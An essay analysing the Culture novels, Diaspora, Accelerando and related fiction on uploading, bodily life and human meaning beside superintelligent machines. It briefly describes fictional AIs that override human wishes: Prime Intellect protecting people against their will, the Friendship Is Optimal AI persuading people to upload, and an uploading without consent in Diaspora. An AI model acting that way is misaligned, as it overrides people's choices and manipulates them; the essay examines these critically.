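# Staying human, uploading or fading away beside superior machine minds: the Culture novels, Diaspora, Accelerando and related fiction

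## The question the novels ask, and the ideas needed to follow them

Since the 1980s, several science fiction writers have set stories in futures where machines do everything better than people and a person can leave the body to live as software. The best known are Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, Greg Egan's *Diaspora* and Charles Stross's *Accelerando*. Two lesser-known works, Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and the fan fiction *Friendship Is Optimal*, begin with one helpful machine that moves humanity into a simulated world. Each author had to decide how people would spend their lives once nobody needs their work and they no longer have to keep a body.

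The novels' answers fall into three groups. People can stay biological, keeping a living body and brain, though both are usually much altered. They can upload, which means moving into software. Or they can fade, which here means dying out, shrinking to a remnant that the dominant minds ignore, or lasting only as a simulation in a machine's memory. One book can contain more than one of these outcomes. In *Diaspora*, so many people have uploaded that those with biological bodies are already rare when the story opens. A novel is weak evidence about which outcome is likely, but a novelist who follows one outcome for several hundred pages has to describe what people do all day, which forecasts of advanced AI seldom attempt.

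### The works

Banks published the Culture series, nine novels and a few shorter pieces, between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a federation of some thirty trillion people scattered through the galaxy. Superintelligences called Minds run its ships and habitats, and nobody has to work.

Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975, when most people live as conscious programs called citizens. They inhabit polises, computers that each house a whole society. After radiation from two colliding stars ravages the Earth, the survivors send a thousand polises into space to find out why the stars collided millions of years early.

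Stross began writing the stories in *Accelerando* in 1998 and published them together as a novel in 2005. Three generations of one family live through a century in which machine minds take the inner planets apart to build computers, and in the later chapters the family lives among refugees on Saturn.

Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and released it free online in 2002. In the novel, a programmer named Lawrence builds a machine that must never let a human come to harm, and the machine then gains the power to remake the universe to suit that rule.

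*Friendship Is Optimal*, published online in 2012 under the pen name Iceman, borrows its setting from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A game company's AI aims to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, and it persuades them to upload into its game until hardly anyone remains outside.

### Superintelligence and benevolence

A superintelligence is a machine mind far better than any human at nearly all thinking. Stories about how one might arise often use the word singularity. The American Interest, in a 2007 review of Stross's *Accelerando*, credits the term to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge's turning point is the arrival of an AI that equals a human and can design machines better than itself. Those machines can design better ones again, and after enough rounds people no longer understand what is going on. Late in *Accelerando*, a single gram of matter can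 simulate, in a few minutes, every life that one person might have lived. The characters use the name Vile Offspring for the posthuman minds that have taken over the inner solar system.

A mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent. A brain cell fires at most about two hundred times a second, while electronic parts switch billions of times a second, so a mind on a computer could in principle live through an hour in one second of clock time. Egan's citizens have a similar speed advantage over people with biological bodies. Not every thinking machine in these books is a superintelligence. The Culture's drones, for instance, are robots with roughly human abilities, and they need the Minds about as much as the humans do.

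A benevolent AI is a superintelligence that cares about people's welfare and acts on that care. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee either, so an author who wants kind machines has to put the kindness in. In *A few notes on The Culture*, a 1994 essay on the background to the novels, Banks concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. He replies that the right design could make them willing to help, and that they might then adopt the aims of the civilisation that produced them. The Culture's machines design their own successors, within the broad limits that a new AI should want to live, want to understand things and enjoy its own thinking.

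Williams gives the machine a rule instead. Prime Intellect may not allow harm to a human through inaction, and the trouble begins because so powerful a machine can perceive so much harm. Obeying such a rule may not amount to caring. In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams treats the story as a case of a programmer getting an AI's friendliness wrong, and points out that the programmer, Lawrence, worked without the later research on what goals such a machine should have. Both stories about helpful AIs are therefore borderline cases under the definition.

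### Uploads and backups

An upload is a person whose mind has been copied from a brain and now runs as software. The word also refers to the act of copying. A scanner first records the structure of the brain in fine detail, including which cells connect to which and how strongly. A human brain has around a hundred trillion such connections. A computer then runs a model based on the recording. If the model leaves out nothing important, it has the person's memories and preferences and answers as the person did. Nobody can do this to a human being today, although researchers have simulated the nervous systems of roundworms, fruit flies and mice to varying degrees. The first uploads in Stross's *Accelerando* are also of simpler animals, in this case lobsters.

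The scan may or may not destroy the brain, and the plots depend on whether it does. *Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of *Diaspora* (Egan, 1997), briefly shows a calm, naked figure coming apart under a grey swarm of nanomachines. Uploading in the novel leaves no body behind, so there is no original to dispute which of the two is the real person. In *Accelerando* the original can survive. Amber, a member of the family's second generation, travels to another star as software in a ship the size of a drink can. The Amber with a body stays behind, rules a small state near Jupiter and has a son whom the traveller has never met.

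Some people made of software were never copied from a brain. In Konishi, the polis where *Diaspora* begins, new citizens grow from a mind seed, a string of instructions that works like a digital genome. The founders translated the first seeds from human DNA nine centuries earlier. In *Accelerando*, the Vile Offspring create the "resimulated", whom they reconstruct from a dead person's writings and the genes of living relatives. On Saturn, these bewildered arrivals read in a welcome leaflet that their memories are fabrications, that they have never been alive before, and that they have no inherent right to the identity they think is theirs. The law therefore distinguishes a copy of a person from a reconstruction, even though copying minds is routine in the book.

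A backup is a stored copy of a mind from which others can restore a dead person. The copy is inactive in storage, and the restored person remembers nothing after the last recording. Backups and spare bodies change the consequences of death. On Stross's Saturn, murder is legal, but the killer has to pay for the victim's new body.

Very few characters in these books are unenhanced humans, people whose bodies and brains no technology has altered. Amber's mother Pamela comes close. She refuses gene therapy, backups, uploading and the implants that connect everyone else to the network, and she grows old and dies, which is an unusual choice by then.

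### The assumption the plots need

All the uploading in these stories assumes that an upload is conscious and that it may count as the same person who went into the scanner. If uploads aren't conscious, a polis is an elaborate machine with nobody in it. If they are conscious but aren't the same people, those who upload die and strangers inherit their memories. The first assumption depends on substrate-independence, the idea that a mind could run on hardware other than a brain. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, describes this as a common assumption, though philosophers still dispute it, as they dispute whether a copy could be the same person. In the essay on the Culture, Banks takes machine consciousness for granted and finds it unlikely that awareness needs a soul or some influence peculiar to living things. Banks is more careful about survival, writing that Culture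 people who have an AI take on their personality "die happy feeling they continue to exist elsewhere", which leaves open whether they do.

### Where the works differ

The books disagree most about whether minds far above the human level exist and what such minds want with people.

| Work | Are there minds far above the human level? | How do they treat people? | What form do most people take? |
|---|---|---|---|
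| Culture novels | Yes, the Minds | Kindly; they run the places where people live | Biological, with inherited genetic changes |
| *Diaspora* | None that rules; citizens think fast but remain recognisably human | No such mind governs anyone | Software citizens |
| *Accelerando* | Yes, the Vile Offspring among others | Mostly with indifference, while using up the planets people live on | Bodies, uploads and simulations, in proportions that depend on who counts as a person |
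| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Yes, one | It protects them from harm, whether or not they want protection | Inhabitants of a simulated world |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Yes, one | It satisfies their values in a form of its own choosing | Uploads living as ponies |

None of the three main works fits a simple contrast between posthuman uploads and unenhanced humans living under kind AI.

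The Culture comes nearest, because its Minds are benevolent and most of its people have bodies. But nearly everyone in the Culture is genetically altered in every cell, though a few prefer to stay closer to the original human stock. According to Banks, a typical citizen has thousands of genetic changes, is born cleverer than an ordinary human, can switch off pain at will, and lives for 350 to 400 years. The contentment of such people is therefore a poor guide to how unaltered people would take to the same life, even if one accepts everything else in the novels.

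In *Diaspora*, uploads and their descendants live without a ruler. The software that creates new citizens in the polis of Konishi is not even sentient. A new mind becomes a citizen once it is aware of itself, and after that no one can alter it without its consent. The founders built this rule into the deepest level of the polis. Kirkus Reviews describes two small minorities beside the software majority: gleisners, conscious programs in robot bodies, and fleshers, who have biological bodies. Danny Yee's review of *Diaspora* (2000) divides the fleshers into "statics", who have stayed near the ancestral form, and "exuberants", who have redesigned themselves, sometimes drastically.

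In *Accelerando* the strongest minds are not benevolent, and uploading does not protect people from them. The review in The American Interest describes the refugees' choice as becoming like the Vile Offspring or continuing to flee. Some readers still found the book fairly cheerful. One posted an essay on LessWrong titled *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, and Stross, the novelist, objected in the comments that the book is "a lot less optimistic" than that. He added that Aineko, the cat-shaped AI that accompanies the family throughout, "is not benevolent" either. Posting as cstross on Hacker News in May 2026, he went further and said that by the end of the book the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations.

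Late in the novel, Stross puts the population of the solar system at either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether one counts the copies that posthumans have made of themselves and the simulations of dead people that the Vile Offspring run. A reader who rejects the assumption about uploads will find far fewer survivors than one who accepts it, and will judge the whole history differently.

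### Meaning, status and agency

Food, health and safety cost almost nothing in most of these futures, so what people stand to lose is meaning, status and agency. Meaning is a person's sense that what they do with their life is worth doing. Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, including machines. Agency is the power to make choices that change what happens.

A character can have one of these without the others. Banks insists that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, so its people have wide agency over their own lives. But they have little status aboard the ships, which can fly without a crew. Banks places the humans there "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The essay adds that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited. In Williams's novel, Caroline can have anything she wants after Prime Intellect rescues her from her deathbed, but she doesn't feel that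 her life means anything.

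## Banks's Culture: people who could upload and mostly stay in bodies

The fullest account of how the Culture works is Banks's essay *A few notes on The Culture*. The novelist Ken MacLeod posted it at Banks's request on 10 August 1994 to Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Banks begins by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, and his tone stays light, but he explains much that the novels mention only in passing. Most of the books in which people come back from the dead as copies appeared later, so a reader also needs those to understand how Banks treated uploading.

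### A society that people can leave

The Culture began about nine thousand years ago, when people from seven or eight humanoid species who had left their own societies to live in space formed a loose federation. Banks thinks that living in space led them to "socialism within, anarchy without". On a planet, a government can surround a rebel town and starve it out. A ship or habitat that supplies its own needs can leave, and a government that destroys it loses everything it might have produced. Inside the ship, everyone relies on the same machinery for air, which pushes people towards sharing.

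Most of their descendants live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity and a day of roughly normal length. At the centre of each ring is a Hub, where an AI, often a Mind, runs transport, manufacturing and communications. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps fifty billion people. That comes to seventy-five trillion, two and a half times the thirty trillion people whom the essay gives the Culture. (In the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, the figure was over eighteen trillion, according to Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series.)

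In the Culture, neither people nor conscious machines have to work. Banks assumes that any job can be done by a machine well below the level of possible consciousness. A factory's computer might astonish a present-day engineer, but a Mind sees it as a glorified calculator, and using it is no more exploitation than letting an insect pollinate a fruit tree. Some work needs intelligent supervision, which people and machines take on because they enjoy it. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match the number who want to do it.

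The Minds still do most of the administration. Norman asks whether this makes them willing slaves, and answers that they can stop whenever they like and that the job takes very little of their attention. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Hub can talk to its inhabitants individually through millions of humanlike bodies while it runs everything else.

The Minds, the Culture's most powerful citizens, are free to leave it, but they stay partly because their makers designed them to enjoy life. In the same novel, Banks describes civilisations that tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values. Those AIs almost immediately Sublimed, which means they left the physical universe for another form of existence. Whole civilisations usually Sublime together. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) argues that humanlike emotions keep the Culture's own machines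 interested in biological people.

### What "biological" means in the Culture

Culture people inherit genetic changes that give them better brains, the ability to switch off pain, improved immune systems and sharper senses. They also recover fully from wounds that would kill or maim an ordinary human. Most are born with drug glands, which are altered glands in the nervous system that release mood-changing compounds on command, without side effects or addiction. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, cites a scene from *The Player of Games* in which the hero, Gurgeh, picks one of some three hundred such drugs to help him think about a board game. Leach notes that the drug is unpopular because it gives no direct pleasure.

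People can change sex simply by continuing to want to, and the body alters itself over about a year. Women ovulate when they choose to and can pause a pregnancy. Dajeil, in *Excession* (1996), has paused hers for forty years. By custom everyone gives birth to one child, including people who were born male.

Banks argues that two of these abilities help reveal social problems. If women had better lives than men, more and more people would become women, until the society noticed that it was treating men badly and fixed that. Likewise, if most people spent their time on drugs, that would show that something was wrong with ordinary life. Banks thinks such corrections brought the Culture to a rough balance thousands of years ago. The argument extends naturally to uploading, although Banks doesn't apply it that way. If life in a body were worse than the alternatives, people who could give it up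 at any time would do so in large numbers.

People in the Culture grow up at a fairly normal pace until the equivalent of their mid-twenties, then hardly age for three hundred years. After that they age faster and die within a few decades. Not all of them look young during those three centuries. Norman points to characters who keep their white hair or elderly faces because they like them.

In the later novels many people also have a neural lace, an implant that grows along with the brain, gives its owner perfect recall and access to databases, and records the contents of the mind. Fetlińska treats the lace as universal, and quotes a line from *Excession* about an agent with no physical alterations apart from the lace, which "didn't count". Norman associates it more with the Culture's secret agents. In *Excession* one man has his lace taken out for a festival with a Primitivism theme, and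 finds that he can't remember people's names. Few people in the Culture move into software, though it would seem only a short step for someone who already keeps part of their memory in a machine.

### Why most people choose to die

Banks mentions four options at the end of a Culture life: dying, staying biologically young for ever, having an AI take on one's personality, or going into Storage, a suspended state from which people wake at a time of their choosing. Leach quotes a similar list from *Excession* that leaves out the AI but adds joining a group mind and accepting an invitation from one of the galaxy's elder civilisations.

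| Choice | What happens to the person | Where Banks describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death | Ageing speeds up after three centuries | Essay and novels |
| Biological immortality | The body stays young without limit | Essay, *Excession* |
| Transcription | An AI takes on the personality | Essay |
| Storage | Life stops until a chosen date or event | Essay, *Excession* |
| Group mind | The person merges with others | *Excession* |
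| Joining an elder civilisation | Nobody in the Culture really knows | *Excession* |
| Virtual afterlife | A copy lives in a simulated world | *Surface Detail* |
| Subliming | The person leaves the physical universe | Several novels, above all *The Hydrogen Sonata* |

A person in storage might wake for one day every hundred years, or only when something especially interesting is happening. In *Excession*, the ship *Sleeper Service* arranges its stored passengers, with their permission, as figures in famous paintings and battle scenes.

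Despite these options, most people die before they reach four hundred. According to Banks, they see death as part of life, because nothing lasts for ever, including the universe, and they think of it as "giving shape to life". The usual funeral reflects this view. Friends gather round the body, and a drone transfers it to the core of the local sun. Its particles then take a million years to reach the surface, where they may end up as light.

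Banks adds that people in the Culture consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. Being thought rude carries more weight there because the Culture has no laws and relies on manners instead. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties and find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the network. Even a murderer is only offered treatment and followed for life by a machine called a slap-drone, to make sure they don't kill again. Nobody would stop a citizen from living for a thousand years, but some neighbours might disapprove.

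Banks doesn't explain how death gives shape to a life. The usual argument is that a person with limited time has to decide what to do first and what to give up, whereas someone with endless time can put everything off. This may be a good reason for life to end at some point, but it isn't a reason to prefer four hundred years to four thousand, and it applies less well to people who can choose to keep living when the time comes.

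Norman quotes two further reasons that Banks gave at a public event in London in 2012. One was that people would get bored with living for ever and "want to have an end". The other was ecological, because the immortal "take up a lot of real estate".

The second reason is weak by Banks's own numbers. Suppose everybody stopped dying and went on having one child each. Every generation would be as large as the one before, so the population would grow by about thirty trillion every four centuries. Two-fifths of the mass of one Earth would make enough Orbitals to hold them. The Culture prefers not to take planets apart, but the loose debris in an average solar system makes at least one Orbital, so six hundred systems would supply enough. The galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, so this growth could continue for a very long time. People might still choose to die because they dislike the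 sprawl, but that would be a matter of taste.

Boredom is harder to judge, and Banks supplies evidence on both sides. Ngaroe QiRia, the oldest person in the Culture, was present at its founding and is still absorbed in the study of sound. Norman judges QiRia by two conditions from the philosopher Bernard Williams: the person who lives on must really be the same person, and the life must appeal to them. Norman thinks QiRia meets both, which seems right for the second. The case for the first is weaker, because it rests on an old friend who meets QiRia again and never doubts who he is, although QiRia has had some of his memories removed. Zakalwe, the mercenary at the centre of *Use of Weapons*, does worse. He is two hundred and twenty years old with the body of a man of thirty, and the extra years have mostly given him more time to remember his crimes.

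These are all reasons to die eventually, but they aren't reasons to avoid uploading, since a person made of software could also die after four centuries. Banks explains the preference for bodies mainly as a fashion. The Culture has gone through long periods in which people lived mostly in what he calls cyberspace, and others in which they altered themselves or their children until they formed separate sub-species. *Excession* describes earlier ages when people looked like birds, balloons or small clouds of smoke. The novels are set in a plainer period, after a return to something more "classical", which Banks implies is probably temporary.

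Travel has followed the same course. Physical tourism shrank drastically when virtual reality first became perfect, but by the time of the stories up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at once. People could stay at home and send a software version of themselves to collect the memories, but they like to go in person.

### Copied minds in the novels

*Look to Windward* is the novel in which Banks most closely examines death among people who don't have to die, a theme noted in the Strange Horizons review. Most of it takes place on an Orbital called Masaq', where many people keep backups. Some of those who do dangerous sports refuse to, and others call them "disposables". A fatal accident is final for them, which is presumably what makes the sport worth doing. Judging by the nickname, most Culture people expect to survive as the restored copy. If they thought of the copy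 as a mere replica, dying without a backup would be no worse for the person who died, and refusing one wouldn't seem daring.

The most striking death in the book is a machine's. The Mind that runs Masaq' was once a warship, and it has lived for centuries with what it did in a great war. It could carry on indefinitely or restore itself from a copy, but it chooses to die. Banks clearly doesn't limit the wish to die to creatures with bodies.

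*Surface Detail* (2010) follows people who come back after dying. Lededje Y'breq is a slave from outside the Culture. Years before the story begins, a Culture ship offered her a reward for a favour. She told it to surprise her, and it secretly gave her a neural lace. When her owner, Veppers, murders her, the lace transmits her mind to another ship. She wakes in a comfortable room with the word SIMULATION glowing at the foot of the bed. The ship holds back her memory of the murder until she has settled in, then lets her design a new body. She could stay in software, but she wants a body so she can go home and kill Veppers.

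The soldier Vatueil has spent much longer as software. He fights in a simulated war, dies, and wakes up for the next mission, once with part of his mind missing because the transfer went wrong. After so many deaths he can no longer tell simulation from reality. When a doctor asks whether he feels he is being punished, he answers "Borderline". At the end he gets a physical body back, and Norman notes his obvious relief.

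The two sides in Vatueil's war are fighting over simulated hells. Some civilisations copy the minds of their dead and torture those they judge wicked, partly to frighten the living into behaving well. A review in Strange Horizons describes how two characters, Prin and Chay, break into one of these hells to bring back evidence against it. Prin gets out and testifies, but Chay remains trapped and eventually receives the power to release one victim a day from the torture by killing them permanently.

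Here Banks comes closest to an argument against uploading. A copy can suffer long after a body would have died, for as long as somebody keeps the computer running. Veppers makes money by housing the hardware for about seventy per cent of the hells, which he keeps on his country estate. The hells give people a reason to care who owns the computer, but they explain little about why people in the Culture stay in bodies, since Minds run the computers there and the virtual afterlives are pleasant. Those who distrust the Minds wouldn't be much safer in bodies, because the same Minds look after the air.

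Even the pleasant afterlives tend to end. Some are like endless holidays, others are quieter places for contemplation, and a few let the personality dissolve slowly into the surrounding information. Banks writes that people who stay for a very long time are prone to boredom or madness.

*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) is about Subliming, the exit that the Culture as a whole declines. The Gzilt, who almost joined the Culture when it began, have set a date to go. Hardly anyone outside the Sublime can find out what it is like. Norman says the usual motive is a sense of completion or plain boredom, and thinks the Sublimed probably live on indefinitely in a form that defies description. About 99.9 per cent of the Gzilt leave. One of the few who stay is Vyr Cossont, a musician who has grown a second pair of arms to play an almost unplayable piece.

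The Gzilt are about the closest thing in the series to a control group for the Culture. They had much the same start and similar technology, but chose to Sublime. In the essay, Banks describes what keeps the Culture busy in the physical universe, though he doesn't use the word Subliming. Its AIs find the galaxy inexhaustibly interesting, and its humans feel useful, indirectly, through the good works of Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations. A society that lost interest in the galaxy and in such work would have less reason to stay.

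### Would the custom last?

Banks expects the Culture's general way of life to last for thousands of generations. The conditions that first made people depend on one another disappeared long ago, so lifelong education now helps sustain it. Banks thinks the Culture would decay unless people were regularly reminded that their comfort took work and needs maintenance. Children who grow up among contented people in bodies, and who learn that clinging to life is slightly embarrassing, will probably feel the same way as adults.

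Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, suggests a different reason for confidence. Heath, a philosopher, recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. The friend said that whatever breeds are released there, their descendants all become the same ordinary dog within a couple of generations. If the Culture is like that, it is what societies become when nothing forces them to be otherwise, and it has nothing further to turn into.

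Street dogs look alike partly because other kinds of dog didn't survive on the street, which is a problem for the comparison. Something similar may have happened in the Culture. People who Sublime, merge into a group mind or move to another civilisation are no longer citizens, and people in Storage are asleep. Those who became AIs may still be around, but they no longer show how humans live. After nine thousand years, a visitor would find a population that mostly lives in bodies and accepts death, even if a great many people had wanted neither.

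Banks's galaxy shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In the essay, it has a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations, hundreds of minor ones, and "an uncountable number" that have withdrawn into private retreats or left the universe. An observer who looked only at the active civilisations would wrongly conclude that most advanced peoples like to stay where they are.

How far this distorts the picture depends on when people leave. Suppose a tenth of every generation left before having a child, and a generation lasted four hundred years. After nine thousand years, only about a tenth of the original family lines would remain, and everyone alive would descend from more than twenty successive generations of people who chose to stay. A liking for bodies would then be close to an inherited trait. But losses on that scale would shrink the population, because custom gives each person only one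 child, and Banks says the population is slowly growing. Immigrants could make up the difference, but the Culture doesn't encourage immigration. So most of those who leave probably do so late in life, after having a child. Their leaving wouldn't make later generations more inclined to stay, but an observer of the Culture would still see only the people who hadn't left.

Banks does follow a few people who went their own way, but readers meet them because another character seeks them out. An agent has to track down QiRia in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, and an old friend from Contact visits Dervley Linter, who settles on Earth in the novella *The State of the Art*. Without these errands, both would have dropped out of the story like everyone else who left. The novels also cover only the years from about 1300 to 2970 by Earth's calendar, less than a fifth of the Culture's history, and all of them fall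 within the same plain phase.

A defender of the Culture could accept all this and say that it does no harm. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* identifies the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and a liberal society promises people a free choice, whatever they choose. Banks also defines membership loosely. When the Culture voted to go to war, a minority with millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals declared itself neutral, and much of it never fully came back. Some citizens have changed their bodies so much that they can no longer have children with the rest, and not everybody speaks the common language. By that standard, the Culture would survive half its population moving into software next century, as people have done before.

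Leach is less sure that the Culture can do without uniformity. In Leach's reading, its people are equal partly because their bodies are so alike that there are no physical differences to discriminate against. Mass uploading would end that, since people in software could think much faster than their neighbours. Norman disagrees that Culture bodies are all the same, citing the variety of appearances in the novels. This only partly answers Leach, because people can look different and still have similar abilities. A better answer is that the Culture already counts Minds as citizens on the same terms as everybody else, even though their abilities are far beyond anyone else's. It could presumably do the same for uploads.

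So the reply works as a defence of the Culture, but it doesn't support the claim that people in general would stay in bodies. If the Culture would be just as healthy with most of its citizens in software, the fact that most of them stay in bodies shows only what they prefer in one period of its history.

The tolerance also has conditions. Citizens who leave for a less advanced civilisation lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage. Citizens who upload or enter Storage face no such penalty.

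Linter tests the principle by wanting to be less altered than the Culture's other people. He has his drug glands and most of his other enhancements removed so he can live and die as a human on Earth in the 1970s. He argues that people there are more natural because they live as they have to, while people in the Culture live as they want to. His friend Diziet Sma replies that an amoeba isn't more natural than a human just because it is cruder. The ship that brought them also thinks he is wrong, but it can't honestly call him mad, so it does as he asks. On Sma's last day on Earth, muggers stab Linter. The ship could easily save his life, but he holds up a hand to refuse, and Sma lets him die.

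## Egan's Diaspora: a software civilisation and the people who refuse to join it

Most people in the Culture keep their bodies and treat software as somewhere to visit, or as a way back from a fatal accident. In *Diaspora*, having a body is the unusual choice, and many people have never had one. In *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan described the novel's future as one in which most of human civilisation has moved inside computers. In January 1998 he told Marisa O'Keeffe that he wanted it to seem "perfectly ordinary to be software" and strange and limiting to have a body. His earlier novel *Permutation City* followed the first people to copy their minds into computers, who found the experience traumatic, whereas the civilisation in *Diaspora* has had nine hundred years to get used to being software.

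### Citizens, gleisners and fleshers

Konishi, the polis where the story begins, runs on hardware two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra. Its citizens meet in simulated places called scapes, where everyone appears as an icon of their own design, such as the plain black silhouette used by the physicist Blanca. Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims, and a citizen who disagrees with it can move to another polis. People in Konishi mostly pursue mathematics and philosophy, and they regard even simulated touch as a violation of someone's autonomy. Ashton-Laval is known for its art, and Carter-Zimmerman for its physics. Yee notes that some charters encourage citizens to turn inward, while others encourage them to stay in touch with the physical world. Citizens argue about this choice more than about whether to have bodies, which they settled for themselves long ago.

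Gleisners have humanlike robot bodies and insist on dealing with the physical world at its own pace. They think the citizens have become remote and self-absorbed. Most gleisners live in space, having long ago left the Earth to the fleshers, and they plan to send sixty-three ships to the nearest stars. The citizens find the plan childish, since a simulated world offers more variety than a colony and takes far fewer resources.

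The exuberants among the fleshers have changed themselves in many ways. Some can live in the sea. The ancestors of the dream apes bred out the ability to speak, apparently in search of innocence. After centuries of such changes, many fleshers can no longer understand one another, and a worldwide flesher society is impossible.

The bridgers, who have a colony near the ruins of Atlanta, are trying to repair this by altering their own minds to form a series of intermediate types between one strain and the next. The series works like a chain of dialects, where villagers at opposite ends may not understand each other, but a message can travel the whole distance because villagers can understand people in the next village.

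Egan says less about the statics, the fleshers who have changed least. In the forum discussion *Diaspora by Greg Egan* (stevebowers and Rynn, 2018), one reader thinks the statics oppose technology, while the other thinks the fleshers are still recovering from an old catastrophe.

A citizen's mind can run about eight hundred times as fast as a flesher's, fast enough to experience more than a month in an hour of clock time. The polises have shared a calendar since 2065, and a citizen who had run at full speed ever since would have lived about 740,000 years. Citizens can also choose a slower pace. In Lokhande, another polis, people have slowed themselves down so far that they can watch continents drift.

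### How Yatima came to exist

The opening chapter describes the creation of one citizen, Yatima, step by step. Many polises assemble new citizens from standard parts, but in Konishi they grow from a seed, and most have between one and twenty parents. About once every forty years, the conceptory, the software that makes new minds, creates an orphan.

The mind seed is a string of a billion instructions, each with sixty-four possible values. Egan seems to have borrowed these numbers from biology. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, which gives sixty-four possible words, and the human genome is about a billion such words long.

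At some positions in the seed, any value but one would wreck the mind. At others, several values have proved safe, and these account for differences in temperament and taste. At the rest, nobody has tried more than one value, and the conceptory can't predict what a new one would do without, in effect, growing the mind. Orphans exist to test new values, so each gets random ones at a thousand of these positions.

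Growth begins in an empty block of computer memory, which Egan calls the womb. The seed's first instructions fill it with forty overlapping waves of numbers, until most places in it differ from their surroundings. A hundred copies of the seed then spread across this landscape. Each copy checks the pattern around it and jumps to a different part of its own instructions, much as cells in an embryo respond to chemical gradients, so identical seeds begin to build different regions of a mind. Next, streams of meaningless pulses run through the half-built networks. The seeds keep the junctions where pulses arrive together and dismantle the rest.

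The unfinished mind then starts requesting data, at first without success. Eventually it reaches the polis library and receives a picture of a lion and the word "lion". From thousands of other pictures and words, it learns to recognise things, then to expect them, and finally to think of a lion when none is in view. After about ten minutes by the clock, the orphan knows ten thousand words and can describe what it sees, but it does not know that it exists.

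That idea comes from other people. The library never responds, so the orphan goes looking for something that does, and in a simulated square it meets three citizens called Inoshiro, Blanca and Gabriel. They teach it a game of pointing and naming. The orphan notices a fourth figure whose movements it can always predict, but doesn't realise that this is its own icon. To make sense of the others, it builds small models of what each of them wants and believes, including one for the fourth figure.

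The last step takes place on an outing to watch the gleisners push an asteroid off course. The orphan flies ahead of the asteroid to show the crowd where it is heading, then discovers that everybody else knew the rock was about to turn. The orphan has to work out what they now think it thinks, and finds no difference between the fourth citizen's beliefs and its own. The two models merge, and the orphan, Yatima, says, "I know what I'm thinking."

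On its 5,023rd check, the conceptory finds that the orphan now meets the polis's definition of self-awareness. It gives the new citizen, Yatima, a pair of numerical keys for proving who they are, and gives up all control over their mind. Egan's narration then switches from "it" to "ve", the pronoun he uses for most citizens, who have no gender.

Yatima isn't a copy of anyone, so the question of whether a copy is the same person as the original doesn't arise. A sceptic has to deny that any program could be conscious, and say at which step the process fell short. The chapter can't prove the sceptic wrong, because a machine that only reported being self-aware might develop in the same way. LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump* calls the process "birth by algorithm" and plainly admires the chapter, but still says that Konishi's citizens don't "exist" in the proper sense.

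Yatima is human by descent, because the first seeds came from human DNA. However wildly the citizens decorate their icons, they nearly always keep the outline of a two-legged ape.

### The gamma-ray burst

Soon after becoming a citizen, Yatima borrows an abandoned gleisner body and goes with Inoshiro to visit the bridgers of Atlanta, where they make friends with a couple, Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini. Twenty-one years later, Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, finds that Lac G-1, a pair of neutron stars (the extremely dense remains of dead stars), is collapsing. Astronomers had expected the two stars to circle each other for another seven million years. Karpal calculates that gamma rays from their collision will reach the Earth within four days.

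Yatima and Inoshiro return to Atlanta to warn a conference of fleshers. They urge everyone to move into the polises, or at least to take shelter. A static diplomat stirs up suspicion that the visitors have come to trick or force people into an Introdus. The word refers to both the mass migration that filled the polises from the late twenty-first century onwards and the technology that made it possible. In an Introdus, machines the size of viruses take a living body apart and record the state of the brain as they turn it into a crystalline computer.

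Many fleshers reject the warning or grasp its urgency too late. The warning they heard in Atlanta had most of the marks of a fraud. The visitors predicted something that accepted physics ruled out, allowed only four days for a decision, and recommended something irreversible. They also came from a society that had long shown little interest in the Earth. Readers are likely to blame the fleshers, because Egan makes the diplomat paranoid and the warning true, but a sensible person might well have turned the visitors away. Even so, digging a shelter would have been an easy precaution.

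The burst wrecks the atmosphere and sets off a mass extinction. Liana dies. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a reader's wiki, records that Orlando is mortally wounded in the storm that follows. Yatima uses an Introdus on him. The scan kills what is left of his body, and he wakes up as a citizen. Over the next few years, citizens and gleisners search for starving or suffocating people and offer to upload them. They save others besides Orlando, although Kirkus Reviews gives the impression that he is the only one. By 3015 the whole planet is dying.

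Ellis (2014) writes in *Recovered Writing*, an essay on personality change in Egan's fiction, that some of the dying never agreed to be uploaded. Konishi's rule against altering anyone without consent covers only citizens, so it did not protect Orlando. He knew about the polises and had stayed out of them, but Yatima put him in one.

Yatima's best defence is that doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they want to live, and that an upload who hates the result can still choose to die, whereas letting him die would have left him no choice. This seems right for an emergency, but it would be a poor excuse for uploading people who had clearly refused, which is more or less what the fleshers at the conference had feared.

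### What the deaths prove about bodies

The burst kills nearly everyone who kept a biological body and hardly anyone else, but that doesn't show the fleshers were wrong to keep theirs. They die because their bodies are fragile, they all live on the surface of one planet, and they have no copies. The gleisners have bodies too, but they survive because theirs can withstand radiation and most of them live away from the Earth. Konishi lies beneath the Siberian tundra and has backups all over the solar system. A biological population spread over many star systems, with backups and spare bodies, would not have the fleshers' weaknesses, and many people in the Culture live this way.

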